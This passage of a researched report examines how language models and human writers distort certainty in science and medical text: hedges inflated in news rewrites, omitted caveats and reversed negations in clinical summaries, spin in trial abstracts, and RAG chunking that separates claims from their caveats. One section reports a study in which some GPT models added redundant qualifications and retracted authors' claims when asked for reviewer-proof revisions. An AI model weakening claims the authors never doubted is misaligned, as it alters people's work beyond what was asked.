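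Length is another possible cause, because a model might delete "may" to shorten a sentence. Shorter rewrites were more likely to inflate certainty. But news rewriting still raised the chance of inflation when the researchers controlled for length, similarity of meaning and the model used. A model can also inflate certainty without changing the length, for example by replacing "suggest" with "prove". Among news rewrites that were at most one word longer or shorter than the source, several models still inflated about 45% to 55%.

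Always choosing the most probable next word made distortion worse, and repeated paraphrasing made the inflation of certainty accumulate in radiology but much less in science. Later sections cover both results.

### Larger models

The models in the table are mostly small and cheap, so Belem and colleagues also tested larger models from three families on news rewriting and radiology paraphrasing. The larger models did better in only some cases. In the news task, distortion fell from 74.8% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% with Claude Opus 4.7, and from 75.3% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 69.5% with Gemini 3.5 Flash. It rose slightly in the GPT family, from 44.3% with gpt-5.4-nano to 46.1% with the full GPT-5.4. In radiology, distortion was only slightly lower with Opus (27.4%) than with Haiku (29.1%).

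Larger models do not all share the bias towards confidence, though they still often fail to reproduce the certainty of the source. In its news rewrites, GPT-5.4 overstated the certainty of 15.1% of the science findings and understated that of 31%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also understated the certainty of radiology sentences more often than it overstated it.

More recent GPT models can err much further on the side of caution. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT and asked for revisions that would hold up under peer review. GPT-4o weakened 15% of the papers' claims or limited them to the tested settings. GPT-5.5 did this to 28% and GPT-6-astra to 38%, and GPT-6-astra also retracted another 7.9%. Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12% and retracted almost none.

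How often the models added unsupported qualifications depended heavily on the request. When the researchers asked only for polishing, no model's output contained more of them than the authors' own text. Most of the added qualifications returned when the researchers asked for scientific accuracy without mentioning reviewers.

Some of this caution was justified. Two PhD students compared the full papers with a sample of the rewrites GPT-6-astra produced when the prompt mentioned reviewers' likely concerns. They agreed that the model had changed 48 of the claims they checked, and both considered 28 of those changes warranted. But both judged 36 of 60 qualifications added by GPT-6-astra and two other models to be redundant. Asking for a careful revision may therefore introduce doubts the authors never had, while asking for a news story removes some that they expressed.

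### Whole documents

Because summarizing a paper differs from rewriting one sentence, Belem and colleagues also tested models on 500 academic abstracts and the complete findings sections of 800 X-ray reports. The five original models paraphrased each abstract in full and also summarized it in a single sentence. An LLM judge matched each claim with its counterpart in the rewrite, then compared their certainty.

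Models distorted 15% to 25% of the matched claims from the abstracts, and inflated them 3.1 to 11.3 times as often as they deflated them. They distorted only 2% to 5% of the matched claims from the X-ray reports, where the ratio of inflation to deflation ranged from 0.9 for Llama to 4.6 for Claude Haiku.

These figures are less reliable than those for single sentences because the researchers did not check the matching judge against human annotators. For radiology, they had 160 test pairs with known changes in certainty, but they also used those pairs to improve the judge's instructions. They had no such test set for abstracts. The results also cover only claims that appear in both texts, so omitting a tentative finding does not count as distortion, although it can make the summary as a whole sound more certain.

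### Press releases and news

Human writers inflate certainty too, and researchers documented this well before language models became common. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, examined 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011. For studies that found only a correlation, they graded the main claim in the paper, the press release and the news on a seven-step scale. A claim that wine "is associated with" cancer ranks near the bottom, followed in rising order by claims that it is "linked to" cancer, "might increase" the risk, "can increase" it and, at the top, "increases" it. A claim counted as exaggerated if it ranked higher than the strongest one in the paper.

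The scale covers causation as well as certainty. Changing "might increase" to "increases" drops a hedge, while changing "is associated with" to "increases" presents a correlation as a cause, even though the original sentence expressed no doubt about the correlation.

The same group later applied the scale to releases from eight journals, in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016). Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the original study with newer releases from the same 20 universities, in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*.

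| Source of press releases | Releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated when the release did | News that exaggerated when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 UK universities, 2011 | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| 8 journals, 2011 | 21% | 80% | 26% |
| 20 UK universities, 2014–15 | 27% | 82% | 16% |

Much of the hype in news stories was already in the press releases that universities and journals had sent out, though journalists often get the blame. News stories were also more likely to include a caveat about a causal claim if the press release did (46% versus 10% in the combined data from 2011). Exaggerated releases did not attract significantly more coverage in any of the three studies, so press offices seem to gain little from them.

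These are themselves correlations, as the researchers acknowledge. In *Claims of causality in health news*, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) ran a randomized trial with 312 press releases from nine press offices, matching the wording of some releases to the strength of the evidence. The effect on headlines was small. With the change, 56% matched the evidence, compared with 52% without it.

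All these studies measure exaggeration against the paper, but papers exaggerate too. *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news* cites an analysis of the 50 health articles most shared online. Reviewers judged that 34% of the academic studies and 48% of the media articles about them overstated the evidence for a causal relation. A model that reproduced such a paper's certainty exactly could still mislead readers.

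Medical news written for physicians can also overstate certainty. *Causal interpretation of correlational studies* examined medical news on the website of the official journal for German physicians. Of 176 headlines, 137 stated a cause without qualification, and 85 of those reported on cohort studies, case-control studies or other research weaker than a randomized trial.

Pei and Jurgens found the opposite. They matched 6,586 findings from abstracts with their descriptions in American news and used a trained model to score the certainty of both. The news versions were slightly less certain, partly because journalists replaced exact numbers with expressions such as "roughly". The method may have contributed to this result. They kept only the clause after a verb such as "find" in each news sentence, which would delete openings like "Scientists have discovered that" before scoring. Those openings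 account for much of the inflation that Belem and colleagues observed.

### Do models distort more than journalists?

Belem and colleagues also ran the same judge on the human-written news sentences that came with the 397 science findings. It flagged a change in certainty in 23.9% of them, compared with 44.3% to 75.3% of the models' news rewrites.

The researchers do not treat this as a controlled comparison. The journalists wrote whole articles, with more context and their own editorial aims, while the models had one sentence and a one-line prompt. A fair test would give both the same findings and instructions.

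The data selection may also favour the journalists. The researchers kept only findings whose news version earlier human raters had judged a close match to the original in content. This would have removed many of the loosest human rewrites, and nobody filtered the models' rewrites this way. The comparison does show that the models were not simply reproducing the average distortion in this set of news sentences, but it does not establish that they are two or three times as unreliable as journalists.

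### What confident wording does to readers

Readers notice caveats. In the experiments reported in *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest* (Bott, Bratton and colleagues, 2019), participants read news reports with and without statements such as "Further research is needed to validate the results". They judged the reports with caveats more cautious, but just as interesting and as easy to understand.

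Liao and colleagues found a similar effect in text revised by AI. Four PhD students read GPT-6-astra's revisions of 20 paragraphs, in either a polished version or one that addressed reviewers' likely concerns. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the authors' certainty at 4.35 in the polished versions and 3.38 in the others. They answered every comprehension question correctly for both, so they understood the same findings despite rating the certainty differently. Four readers are too few to say much about readers in general, and the versions differed in more than their hedges.

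Belem and colleagues use experiments with AI answers to link an impression of the authors to a belief about the world. They cite Wu and colleagues (2025) as evidence that more confident answers change people's beliefs more, and Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) as evidence that confident wording encourages people to rely on a model too much. Those experiments concern answers to questions and do not test what happens when a summary turns one "may" into "is".

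Some changes of wording matter little to readers. Bratton and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people reading news headlines did not consistently distinguish "might increase", "linked to" and "associated with". Much of the exaggeration in the press disappears if changes among those three do not count. Fradera (2017) reports in the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest* that only a fifth of the articles in the 2014 data were exaggerated by this standard. The slight shifts that make up most of the distortion in model rewrites may also matter little to readers. A change from "might increase" to "increases" still counts as an exaggeration by this standard.

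Gershman and Ullman (2023), in *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, found that people who read that one thing "is associated with an increased risk" of another tended to infer that the first causes the second. A model that copies such a sentence word for word is faithful to its source, but its readers may still infer causation. An explicit caveat that the study cannot show cause and effect would address this mistake more directly.

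SciCommBites' *Hitting the brakes on the hype train* describes a study in which presenting discoveries as certain or uncertain had little effect on readers' trust in the scientists. The news itself seemed more credible when the scientists who had worked on a study stated its limitations, but not when outsiders did. Writers sometimes leave out such caveats for fear of seeming unreliable, but these findings give them little reason to.

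## Missing caveats and reversed negations in medical summaries

The summary of drug A that leaves out kidney disease is otherwise accurate, so a doctor who checked each of its sentences against the trial report would find no errors.

### Omission and distortion

The kidney summary contains an omission. Every sentence in it is true to the source, but it misleads the reader by leaving one out. The missing sentence might report an exclusion, a harm or a weakness in the evidence. A distortion is a statement that the source does not support, such as "Drug A lowered systolic pressure" when the source says it "may have lowered" it. Mishandling a negation can produce either error. Deleting "It did not reduce strokes" is an omission, while changing it to "It reduced strokes" is a distortion.

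A reader can find distortions by checking each sentence of the summary against the source, but finding omissions means going through the source, which is usually much longer, and judging whether the summary needed each sentence it left out. Many automatic checkers only check the summary's sentences against the source, as a later section explains.

### When an omission is an error

Every summary leaves out most of its source, so an omission is not an error in itself. One test is to put the caveat back and ask whether the reader would now decide differently. If d(S) is the decision a reader would make from summary S, and q is the missing caveat, the omission is an error when

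d(S + q) ≠ d(S).

A doctor who saw the caveat about drug A would look for another trial or choose another drug for a patient with kidney disease, but would still prescribe drug A to a patient with healthy kidneys. Omitting the caveat is therefore an error for some readers, and a summarizer seldom knows who the reader will be. A summary for general use should keep any caveat that would change the decision of a likely reader. Kidney disease is common among people with high blood pressure, so the summary of drug A should keep this caveat.

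Omissions are harder to judge when each missing caveat is minor on its own. Suppose the report also mentioned that a fifth of the patients dropped out, that the manufacturer paid for the trial, and that patients knew which treatment they were getting. Restoring any one of these facts might not change the doctor's mind, but restoring all three might persuade the doctor to wait for a better trial. The test therefore has to consider all the omissions together. A short summary could still pass if it warned in one sentence that the trial had serious weaknesses.

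Medical researchers already use versions of this test. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) counts a missing finding as clinically significant only if its absence would affect diagnosis, management or clinical decisions. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of discharge instructions, counts missing information as an "omission" only if safe and effective care requires it. *Extrinsically-Focused Evaluation of Omissions in Medical Summarization* (2023) was an early attempt to automate the judgment. It used a language model to list possible diagnoses based on a patient's conversation, then related each fact to those diagnoses and scored its importance and uniqueness.

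### Errors in consultation notes

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed count of both kinds of error. It covers 450 clinical notes from 18 experiments of 25 consultations each. In nearly all the experiments, GPT-4 wrote the notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations, and the researchers varied the prompt or the sequence of steps.

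Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript, and every sentence of the transcript against the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error was "major" if leaving it uncorrected could change the patient's diagnosis or management, a criterion close to the decision test. Asgari and colleagues use "hallucination" for a sentence in the note that the transcript does not support, which counts as a distortion in this report.

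The table gives their counts. The last two columns divide those counts by the 450 notes.

| Error | Count | Rate | Major | All per note | Major per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 191 | 1.47% of 12,999 note sentences | 84 (44%) | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Omission | 1,712 | 3.45% of 49,590 transcript sentences | 286 (17%) | 3.8 | 0.64 |

Of the 191 hallucinations, 82 were fabrications and 56 were negations, in which the note denied a clinically relevant fact. Another 33 mixed up unrelated topics, and 20 gave a cause for a condition without support from the transcript.

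The two rates are not directly comparable because they have different denominators. For the omission rate, the doctors counted only clinically relevant missing sentences but divided by every sentence in the transcript, which in an ordinary consultation would include greetings and small talk. The model must therefore have omitted more than 3.45% of the relevant sentences.

The notes contained more than three major omissions for every major hallucination. Asgari and colleagues stress that a hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major, but omissions were about nine times as common.

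A rate of 1.47% also sounds lower than it is for someone who reads whole notes. The average note had 29 sentences. If hallucinations fell at random, the share of notes with at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁹ ≈ 35%.

By the same calculation, about 56% of notes would contain at least one major error of either kind. The real shares are probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in particular notes and experiments.

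In one experiment, the model extracted a list of facts and then wrote each note from the list. It made 25 major hallucinations in 25 notes, almost a third of the total for all 18 experiments. The best prompt for structured notes led to two major hallucinations and no major omissions. The pooled rates therefore do not describe any system that a clinic would use. Even the best result is uncertain, because finding no major omissions in 25 notes is compatible with a true rate of up to about one note in nine.

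Doctors make these errors too. In one of the 18 experiments, clinicians wrote the notes themselves, and their notes had slightly more hallucinations but fewer omissions than the model's. Asgari and colleagues cite earlier research that found an average of about one error and four omissions in each human-written note, though that research may have used different criteria.

All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose product supplied the first prompts they tested. The hallucination rate they reported is also at the bottom of the published range. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2026), a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarization, cites a review of 30 studies that reported rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Only one of the 30 analysed the risk to patients.

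### Hospital records

The error rate is much higher when counted by summary than by sentence. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 summarize doctors' notes from 100 real emergency visits in San Francisco. Emergency medicine residents found that 47% of the summaries omitted relevant information, 42% contained invented information, and 10% contradicted the original note. Only 33% had no errors. The omissions included a heart murmur and a concern that a patient had overdosed on Tylenol.

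Most of the errors could have done little damage. An emergency physician rated each one for potential harm from 0 to 7, and the average was 0.57. However, three errors scored 4 or more, the level at which permanent harm is possible. In one, GPT-4 attributed a patient's vertigo to a probable stroke, although the diagnosis was migraine. In the other two cases, one summary left out that staff had activated the hospital's stroke protocol, and another left out an eye pressure measurement. At that rate, a department that discharged 100 patients a day would produce about three such errors daily, unless doctors caught them.

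Omissions had a higher average harm score (0.67) than hallucinations (0.42), whereas Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations more serious. Part of the difference may come from the data. Fifteen of the hallucinations in the emergency summaries filled gaps left by privacy redactions, which doctors working with complete records would not encounter.

Doctors who try such tools also complain about missing information more often than wrong information. In Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians commented on 147 summaries from a tool built into a hospital's record system. They reported missing information 46 times and hallucinations or other wrong information five times. One summary omitted that doctors were assessing the patient for a kidney transplant, although a note the tool had summarized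 mentioned the assessment.

Positive comments (71) were more common than either complaint. The tool also used the original GPT-4 from March 2023, which could process only a few notes at once. But Kahl and colleagues point out that missing information is harder to detect than a hallucination. A physician who doesn't reopen the notes can't notice most omissions, so 46 is probably an undercount.

A model can also omit less than a person does. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians who rated summaries of simulated patient records thought the AI versions were better at avoiding important omissions but less selective. Only 40.5% agreed that the AI summaries were free of superfluous information, compared with 91.9% for the clinicians' summaries. A summarizer that includes nearly everything will rarely lose a caveat, but the reader has to find it among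 unnecessary details.

### Findings turned into their opposites

Williams and colleagues report that one of GPT-4's emergency summaries called a HINTS exam positive when the original note recorded it as negative. The exam is a bedside check of eye movements that helps doctors tell a stroke from an inner-ear disorder in a patient with persistent vertigo. Doctors usually call it positive if it points to a stroke. A doctor who later saw the patient and had only the summary might order a brain scan, or wonder why nobody had ordered one. The error scored no higher than 3 for potential harm.

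The reviewers' comments describe at least three more reversals among the ten inaccuracies, which brings the total to at least four in 100 summaries. GPT-4 wrote that an abnormal pelvic scan was normal, that a patient who had never smoked was a former smoker, and that staff had given a painkiller when they had only ordered it.

Asgari and colleagues found more, with 56 in 450 notes, or about one for every eight. They considered these the most worrying hallucinations, partly because many appeared in the treatment and follow-up plan. A reader without the transcript has little chance of telling which version is right.

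Their category covers more than flipped results, however. In an example from the preprint's supplement, Asgari and colleagues describe a patient who reported tiredness and feeling hot. The model left out both symptoms and wrote "No other significant symptoms", which turned an omission into a false statement. The reviewers rated the error as major. In another note, the model wrote that the patient had no stiffness or loss of motion in the joints, although the consultation had covered only the neck. The reviewers classed this as a minor fabrication, but it is also a negation that lost its restriction to the neck.

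These two studies suggest that GPT-4, as it stood in 2023, made roughly 4 to 12 reversals per 100 documents. Neither provides much evidence about current models. Radiology reports contain many negative findings, so they should be a good source of newer figures, but much of the research on them uses artificial errors. *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2025) illustrates a negation error with "no signs of pneumonia" becoming "signs of pneumonia". Such examples are useful for training and testing error detectors, but they cannot show how often a summarizer makes the mistake unprompted. The radiology results of Belem and colleagues don't show this either, because they measure changes in certainty.

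### Missing harms in summaries of research

Summaries of medical research can omit side effects and weaknesses in the evidence, while summaries of patient records can omit symptoms and test results. In *Summarizing clinical evidence utilizing large language models for cancer treatments*, experts reviewed AI-written synopses of the evidence on cancer drugs. Many of their comments, across different models and treatments, mentioned missing or inadequate safety information.

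A Llama model made a more specific error about ENDURANCE, a trial that compared two drug combinations for multiple myeloma. It wrote that one combination was as effective as the other and easier to tolerate, but the trial had not shown any advantage in tolerability. A doctor choosing between them could well decide differently after reading the correct result. Some of the synopses cited studies that do not exist, so the models were evidently not just condensing documents they had been given. A summarizer with the trial reports in its prompt might do better.

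Human summaries of research are an imperfect standard for judging AI summaries. Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, used a panel of five models to check each fact in a summary against the original title and abstract. The panel rejected 9.6% of the facts in AI summaries of prostate cancer research and 40.6% of those in plain-language summaries written by people. However, the two sets covered different papers, and many of the rejected human statements were probably background explanations for lay readers. Like the faithfulness score for RAG systems, the method cannot detect when a summary leaves out a side effect.

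### Spin in trial abstracts

Sometimes the caveat is already missing from the text the model receives. Medical researchers call reporting "spin" when it makes a treatment look better than the data justify, for example by emphasizing a secondary result when the main one showed no benefit. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether spin affects language models.

The study used 30 abstracts of cancer trials from a 2014 experiment on human readers. Each trial had failed to show a significant benefit on its main outcome, but its abstract promoted the treatment anyway. The 2014 researchers had written a neutral version of each abstract and replaced the drug names with labels such as "treatment A".

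One trial compared treatment A with another drug in 400 women with advanced breast cancer. The hazard ratio for progression was 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.14), where values below 1 favour A. The data were therefore compatible with anything from a 26% lower rate of progression to a 14% higher one. The spun abstract concluded that A was "at least as effective" as its comparator, while the neutral version concluded that it "was not more effective". The neutral version also included two results missing from the spun one. Death rates were similar (35.4% with A and 33.5% with the other drug), and the drugs did not differ significantly in how long patients stayed on treatment before it failed.

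Yun and colleagues asked 22 models to rate from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. On average, the models gave ratings 3.38 points higher for the spun abstract than for the neutral one. The gap was 0.71 points among the clinicians and cancer researchers in the 2014 experiment, and every model had a larger gap than that. Both versions of the breast cancer abstract contained the same hazard ratio, so a reader relying on the numbers would have had little reason to rate them differently.

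Even models that recognized spin with over 80% accuracy were swayed by it more than the experts were. When asked directly whether an abstract contained spin, the models were right 67% of the time on average, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time. Prompting the models to look for spin before rating the treatment helped considerably, as a later section describes.

The spin also carried over into the summaries. The 22 models rewrote each abstract at a ten-year-old's reading level, and three models then rated the treatments from these plain-language versions. Treatments from spun abstracts still scored 2.47 to 4.32 points higher, depending on the rating model, and these gaps were close to those for the original abstracts. Yun and colleagues could not tell whether summarizing makes spin worse, and they did not test whether lay readers would react as the three models did.

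In a second test, with 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, the gaps between summaries were smaller, at 0.80 to 1.70 points. GPT-4o wrote the neutral versions this time and may have left some of the spin in. All 22 models date from 2024 or earlier.

Some of these losses come from the abstract. A model that repeats "at least as effective" is reporting the abstract accurately, and it cannot restore death rates that it never received. The result of the decision test therefore depends on the source used for comparison, since the summary keeps everything in the spun abstract but lacks trial results that might change a doctor's choice of drug. Giving the model the full paper would at least make those results available.

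### When the evidence is uncertain

Systematic reviews, which combine all the suitable studies on a question, often conclude that the answer is not yet known. Cochrane, an international organization that produces them, rates the certainty of each conclusion as high, moderate, low or very low. The rating determines the wording of its plain-language summaries. According to *Classification of Cochrane Plain Language Summaries by Conclusiveness*, the suggested wording for a large effect with high certainty is that the treatment "causes a large reduction" in an outcome. For very low certainty, it is that the effect is unclear. A summarizer that simplifies this wording can remove the information about certainty.

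In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) tested whether models reach the same conclusions as systematic reviews when given the same studies, as full text or abstracts. Their benchmark, MedEvidence, contains 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. Each asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same when one treatment is compared with another. The model can also answer that the data are insufficient or the effect is uncertain.

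The best of the 24 models, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62.4% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 matched them on 60.4%. All the models did poorly when the right answer was "uncertain effect". Even the more accurate ones seldom chose it and often confused it with "no difference". That mistake resembles a reversed negation, because it turns a lack of evidence for a difference into a claim that the treatments don't differ.

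All 24 models failed one question about Covid-19 in schools. The trial behind it compared daily testing with ten days of isolation for people who had been in contact with a case. The Cochrane reviewers judged the effect on infections uncertain because staff test data were missing from 24% of the schools that used isolation and 17% of those that used daily testing, and because the confidence interval was wide. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference" and mentioned neither problem. It cited a rate ratio of 0.96 with an interval from 0.75 to 1.22, which allows for anything from 25% fewer infections with daily testing to 22% more. That figure also covered only infections with symptoms, although the question was about all infections. A head teacher who read "no difference" might drop isolation without hesitation, when the answer "uncertain" might have led them to wait or watch cases more closely.

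The models in MedEvidence had to judge for themselves that the evidence was weak, which is harder than copying a warning from a review, so the benchmark does not quite measure the loss of a caveat. It also does not test hedges, since an answer of "lower" counts as correct whether the review said a treatment "reduces" an outcome or "may reduce" it.

Polzak and colleagues conclude that models lack scepticism towards weak studies. Part of their evidence is that DeepSeek V3 answered 92% of questions correctly when every individual study agreed with the review, but only 41% when none did. This comparison is partly circular. The researchers had used DeepSeek V3 to decide whether each study agreed, so the first group consists of questions that the model had already answered correctly from each study alone. The models as a group also did worse when Cochrane had rated the evidence as less certain.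 This is better support because the rating came from the reviewers rather than from DeepSeek V3.

*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) reports that the strength of evidence can be read from models' internal states but not from the grades they give when asked. If this also holds when models write summaries, they omit some warnings even though their internal states indicate that the evidence is weak.

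## Chunking: when a claim and its caveat are stored apart

Most of the models in the medical studies received the caveat in their source text but dropped it while writing. In a RAG system, splitting documents into chunks can keep the caveat from reaching the model at all.

Suppose the hospital's system puts a boundary after each sentence of the report on drug A. It stores three chunks:

- "In 212 adults with mild hypertension, drug A may have lowered systolic pressure by 4 mmHg over 12 weeks."
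- "It did not reduce strokes."
- "Patients with kidney disease were excluded."

The embedding model converts each of the three chunks into a vector separately. A doctor then asks whether drug A lowers blood pressure. The chunk about blood pressure matches the question closely. The chunks about strokes and kidney disease mention neither drug A nor blood pressure, and the other ten thousand trial reports contain many sentences like them. If the system passes the five best matches to the language model, the other four will probably be blood pressure results from other trials. The language model answers that drug A may lower systolic pressure in adults with mild hypertension. That answer is faithful to the chunks it received, but it doesn't warn the doctor to be cautious with a patient who has kidney disease.

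A question about strokes could produce a worse error, because the search might return "It did not reduce strokes" from a report on another drug. A model that reads this sentence beside a chunk about drug A could easily take "it" to mean drug A. Embeddings also represent negation poorly, which a later section covers.

Real chunks are longer than one sentence, and OpenAI's default of 800 tokens would hold this whole report. But a full trial paper can be many thousands of tokens long, with the main result in the abstract, the exclusions in the methods section and the weaknesses near the end.

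### Cut sentences, lost references and distant caveats

Splitting can do three kinds of damage, and they call for different repairs.

A system that splits text by token count can cut a sentence anywhere. If one chunk ends with "It did not" and the next begins with "reduce strokes", the second chunk loses the negation. Lists are at risk even when the system splits only at line breaks. Jalocha and Michelsen (2026) split Polish statutes this way in *CRAwLeR*, a thesis on searching Danish and Polish law. In one chunk, a minister "shall determine, by means of a regulation:", and a separate chunk holds the list item "the competent entity to conduct the examinations". Nothing in the item shows that the minister still has to name that entity. The loss would be worse in an insurance policy that lists its exclusions under "This policy does not cover:", because every item would lose its "not".

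A lost reference is a word such as "it" or "the company" whose meaning depends on text in another chunk. *Late Chunking* (Günther, Mohr and colleagues, 2024) uses Wikipedia's article on Berlin as an example. Only the first sentence names the city, so an embedding model that processes the later sentences separately has trouble linking "its" and "the city" to Berlin. *Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* (2025) gives the example "He became emperor in 1804", which a search for Napoleon may miss. Even if the search finds the sentence, the model reading it still has to work out who "he" was.

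A chunk that contains a claim but not its distant caveat still seems complete, because it is grammatical and names its subject. The caveat may be in a limitations section, a footnote or another article of the law. Sometimes the claim refers to it. A Danish housing statute in Jalocha and Michelsen's data says that the municipal board allocates vacant homes for the elderly "except per § 55, stk. 1". A model that receives only this chunk can tell that there is an exception but not that it concerns agreements under which a housing organisation takes over the allocation. In that data, a provision and the text it refers to could be tens of thousands of tokens apart. Abstracts of medical papers rarely contain even a reference to the caveat.

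### Returning more of the original text

The table lists six common repairs and the damage each can undo.

| Repair | What it changes | Cut sentence | Lost reference | Distant caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | Neighbouring chunks share some text | Yes, if the overlap is long enough | Only if the name is close by | No |
| Larger chunks | The document has fewer boundaries | Mostly | Often | Only if one chunk holds both |
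| Parent-document retrieval | The system matches small chunks but returns the longer passages around them | Mostly | Often | Only if the passage includes it |
| Standalone propositions | A model rewrites the text as single facts | Yes | Yes | No, but search may find it more easily |
| Contextual retrieval | A model adds a short context to each chunk | Sometimes | Yes | Only if the context mentions it |
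| Late chunking | The system embeds the whole document, then splits it | In search only | In search only | No, but search may find it more easily |

Overlap is cheap to set up but enlarges the index. If each chunk shares a proportion r of its text with the next, the number of chunks grows by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − r).

An overlap of 20% therefore means 25% more chunks, and OpenAI's default of 50% means twice as many. *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering* (Bennani and Moslonka, 2026) found no measurable benefit from overlap. An 8-billion-parameter Mistral model answered short factual questions from Wikipedia, with chunks of 50 to 500 tokens. Adding overlap changed the rate of exactly correct answers by no more than 0.001.

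This is good evidence against overlap for short factual questions but weak evidence about qualifiers, because a name or date can be correct even if the chunk has lost the sentence that limits it. The researchers also used a search method based on weighted words rather than ordinary embeddings, and they advise testing their findings on legal and technical documents before relying on them there.

A simpler remedy for cut sentences is to end chunks only where sentences end. In the same experiments, sentence-based chunks gave better answers than chunks cut by token count. They also matched semantic chunks, which group neighbouring sentences by similarity of meaning and take more computation, until the retrieved text exceeded about 5,000 tokens.

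Larger chunks keep more claims with their qualifiers, but they make the search less precise. A chunk has only one vector, so a sentence about kidney disease has little influence on the vector of a 2,000-token chunk. A search for that exclusion may miss the chunk, although a model that receives the chunk for another reason can still read the sentence. Answers can also get worse as the retrieved text grows. In Bennani and Moslonka's tests, the decline began above about 2,500 tokens, and at 10,000 tokens the answers' similarity to the reference answers was 4% to 5% lower. The threshold depends on the model and may well be higher for a larger one.

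Parent-document retrieval avoids part of this trade-off by matching the question to single sentences or facts, then giving the model the passages they came from. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested this on English Wikipedia in *Dense X Retrieval* (2023). With the embedding model Contriever, the top five passages contained the answer for 43.0% of questions when the system matched whole passages, and for 52.7% when it matched single facts and returned their passages. With a model already trained on pairs of questions and passages, the share rose only from 65.2% to 68.0%.

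Their passages averaged just under 60 words, long enough to show what "it" refers to but rarely long enough to include text from a limitations section. A developer could instead return the whole section or paper, with every caveat in it, but the long prompt would cost more and distract the model.

### Rewriting the chunks

Chen and colleagues split text into single facts, which they call propositions. Each proposition expresses one distinct piece of meaning, is too small to split further, and includes whatever context a reader needs to understand it. The researchers had GPT-4 split 42,000 passages into propositions, then trained a smaller model on the results. That model turned Wikipedia into 257 million propositions of about 11 words each.

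This rewriting might turn "It did not reduce strokes" into "Drug A did not reduce strokes in a 12-week trial of 212 adults with mild hypertension", and the kidney sentence into "The trial of drug A excluded patients with kidney disease". Both sentences now name the drug, so a search for drug A is more likely to find them. But the exclusion is still stored separately from the result it limits, so the search can return one without the other.

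The definition's requirements that a unit be as small as possible and include necessary context can also conflict. A splitter that aims for the smallest possible units could separate "Drug A may have lowered systolic pressure by 4 mmHg" from "The trial lasted 12 weeks" and "The participants had mild hypertension". The trial's length and the participants' condition, which the original sentence kept with the claim, would then be as easy to lose as the kidney caveat. Whether this breaks the rule about including necessary context depends on what counts as necessary. Chen and colleagues checked 445 of their model's propositions by hand and found that the source did not fully support 6 of them and that 14 could not stand alone. The check for support would not catch a missing time limit, because the source does support the shorter claim.

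Contextual retrieval, a method from Anthropic's 2024 post *Introducing Contextual Retrieval*, adds context to each chunk and keeps the original wording. The system gives a language model the whole document and the chunk, and the model generates 50 to 100 tokens of context explaining where the chunk fits in the document. The system puts this context in front of the chunk, then embeds the combined text and adds it to a keyword index. In Anthropic's example, the chunk reads "The company's revenue grew by 3% over the previous quarter." The added context identifies the company as ACME and the period as the second quarter of 2023.

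Anthropic tested the method on code, fiction and scientific papers. It measured how often the top 20 chunks failed to include a relevant passage.

| System | Failure rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings of plain chunks | 5.7% | – |
| Embeddings with contexts | 3.7% | 35% |
| Embeddings and keyword index, both with contexts | 2.9% | 49% |
| The same, plus a reranker | 1.9% | 67% |

The percentages in the last column are relative. In absolute terms, adding contexts to the embeddings helped retrieve 2 more of every 100 relevant passages. Only the 35% reduction isolates the effect of the contexts, because the larger reductions also reflect keyword search and reranking, which Anthropic found help on their own.

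A good context restores lost references. It could also restore distant caveats if the model wrote "From a trial of drug A that excluded patients with kidney disease" before the blood pressure result. But the prompt gives the context's purpose as "improving search retrieval of the chunk" and does not mention limitations. The context is itself a short summary of a long document, so it can lose qualifiers too. If the model writes "From a trial showing that drug A lowers blood pressure", the index will contain a firmer claim than the report's, and the system may attach it to several chunks.

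Jalocha and Michelsen's housing statute example shows an omission of this kind. A Qwen model with 235 billion parameters wrote a context for the chunk about vacant homes. The context correctly described the waiting list and the order of allocation but omitted the exception that the test question was about. The chunk still contained the words "except per § 55", but the context did not explain them and only restated what the chunk already made clear.

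Developers also have to decide whether to give the context to the model that writes the answer. Anthropic suggests that doing so may improve answers, provided the prompt distinguishes the context from the chunk. If the system uses the context only for indexing, the search will find "It did not reduce strokes" more easily, but the text passed to the model will still not name the drug.

### Embedding first, splitting later

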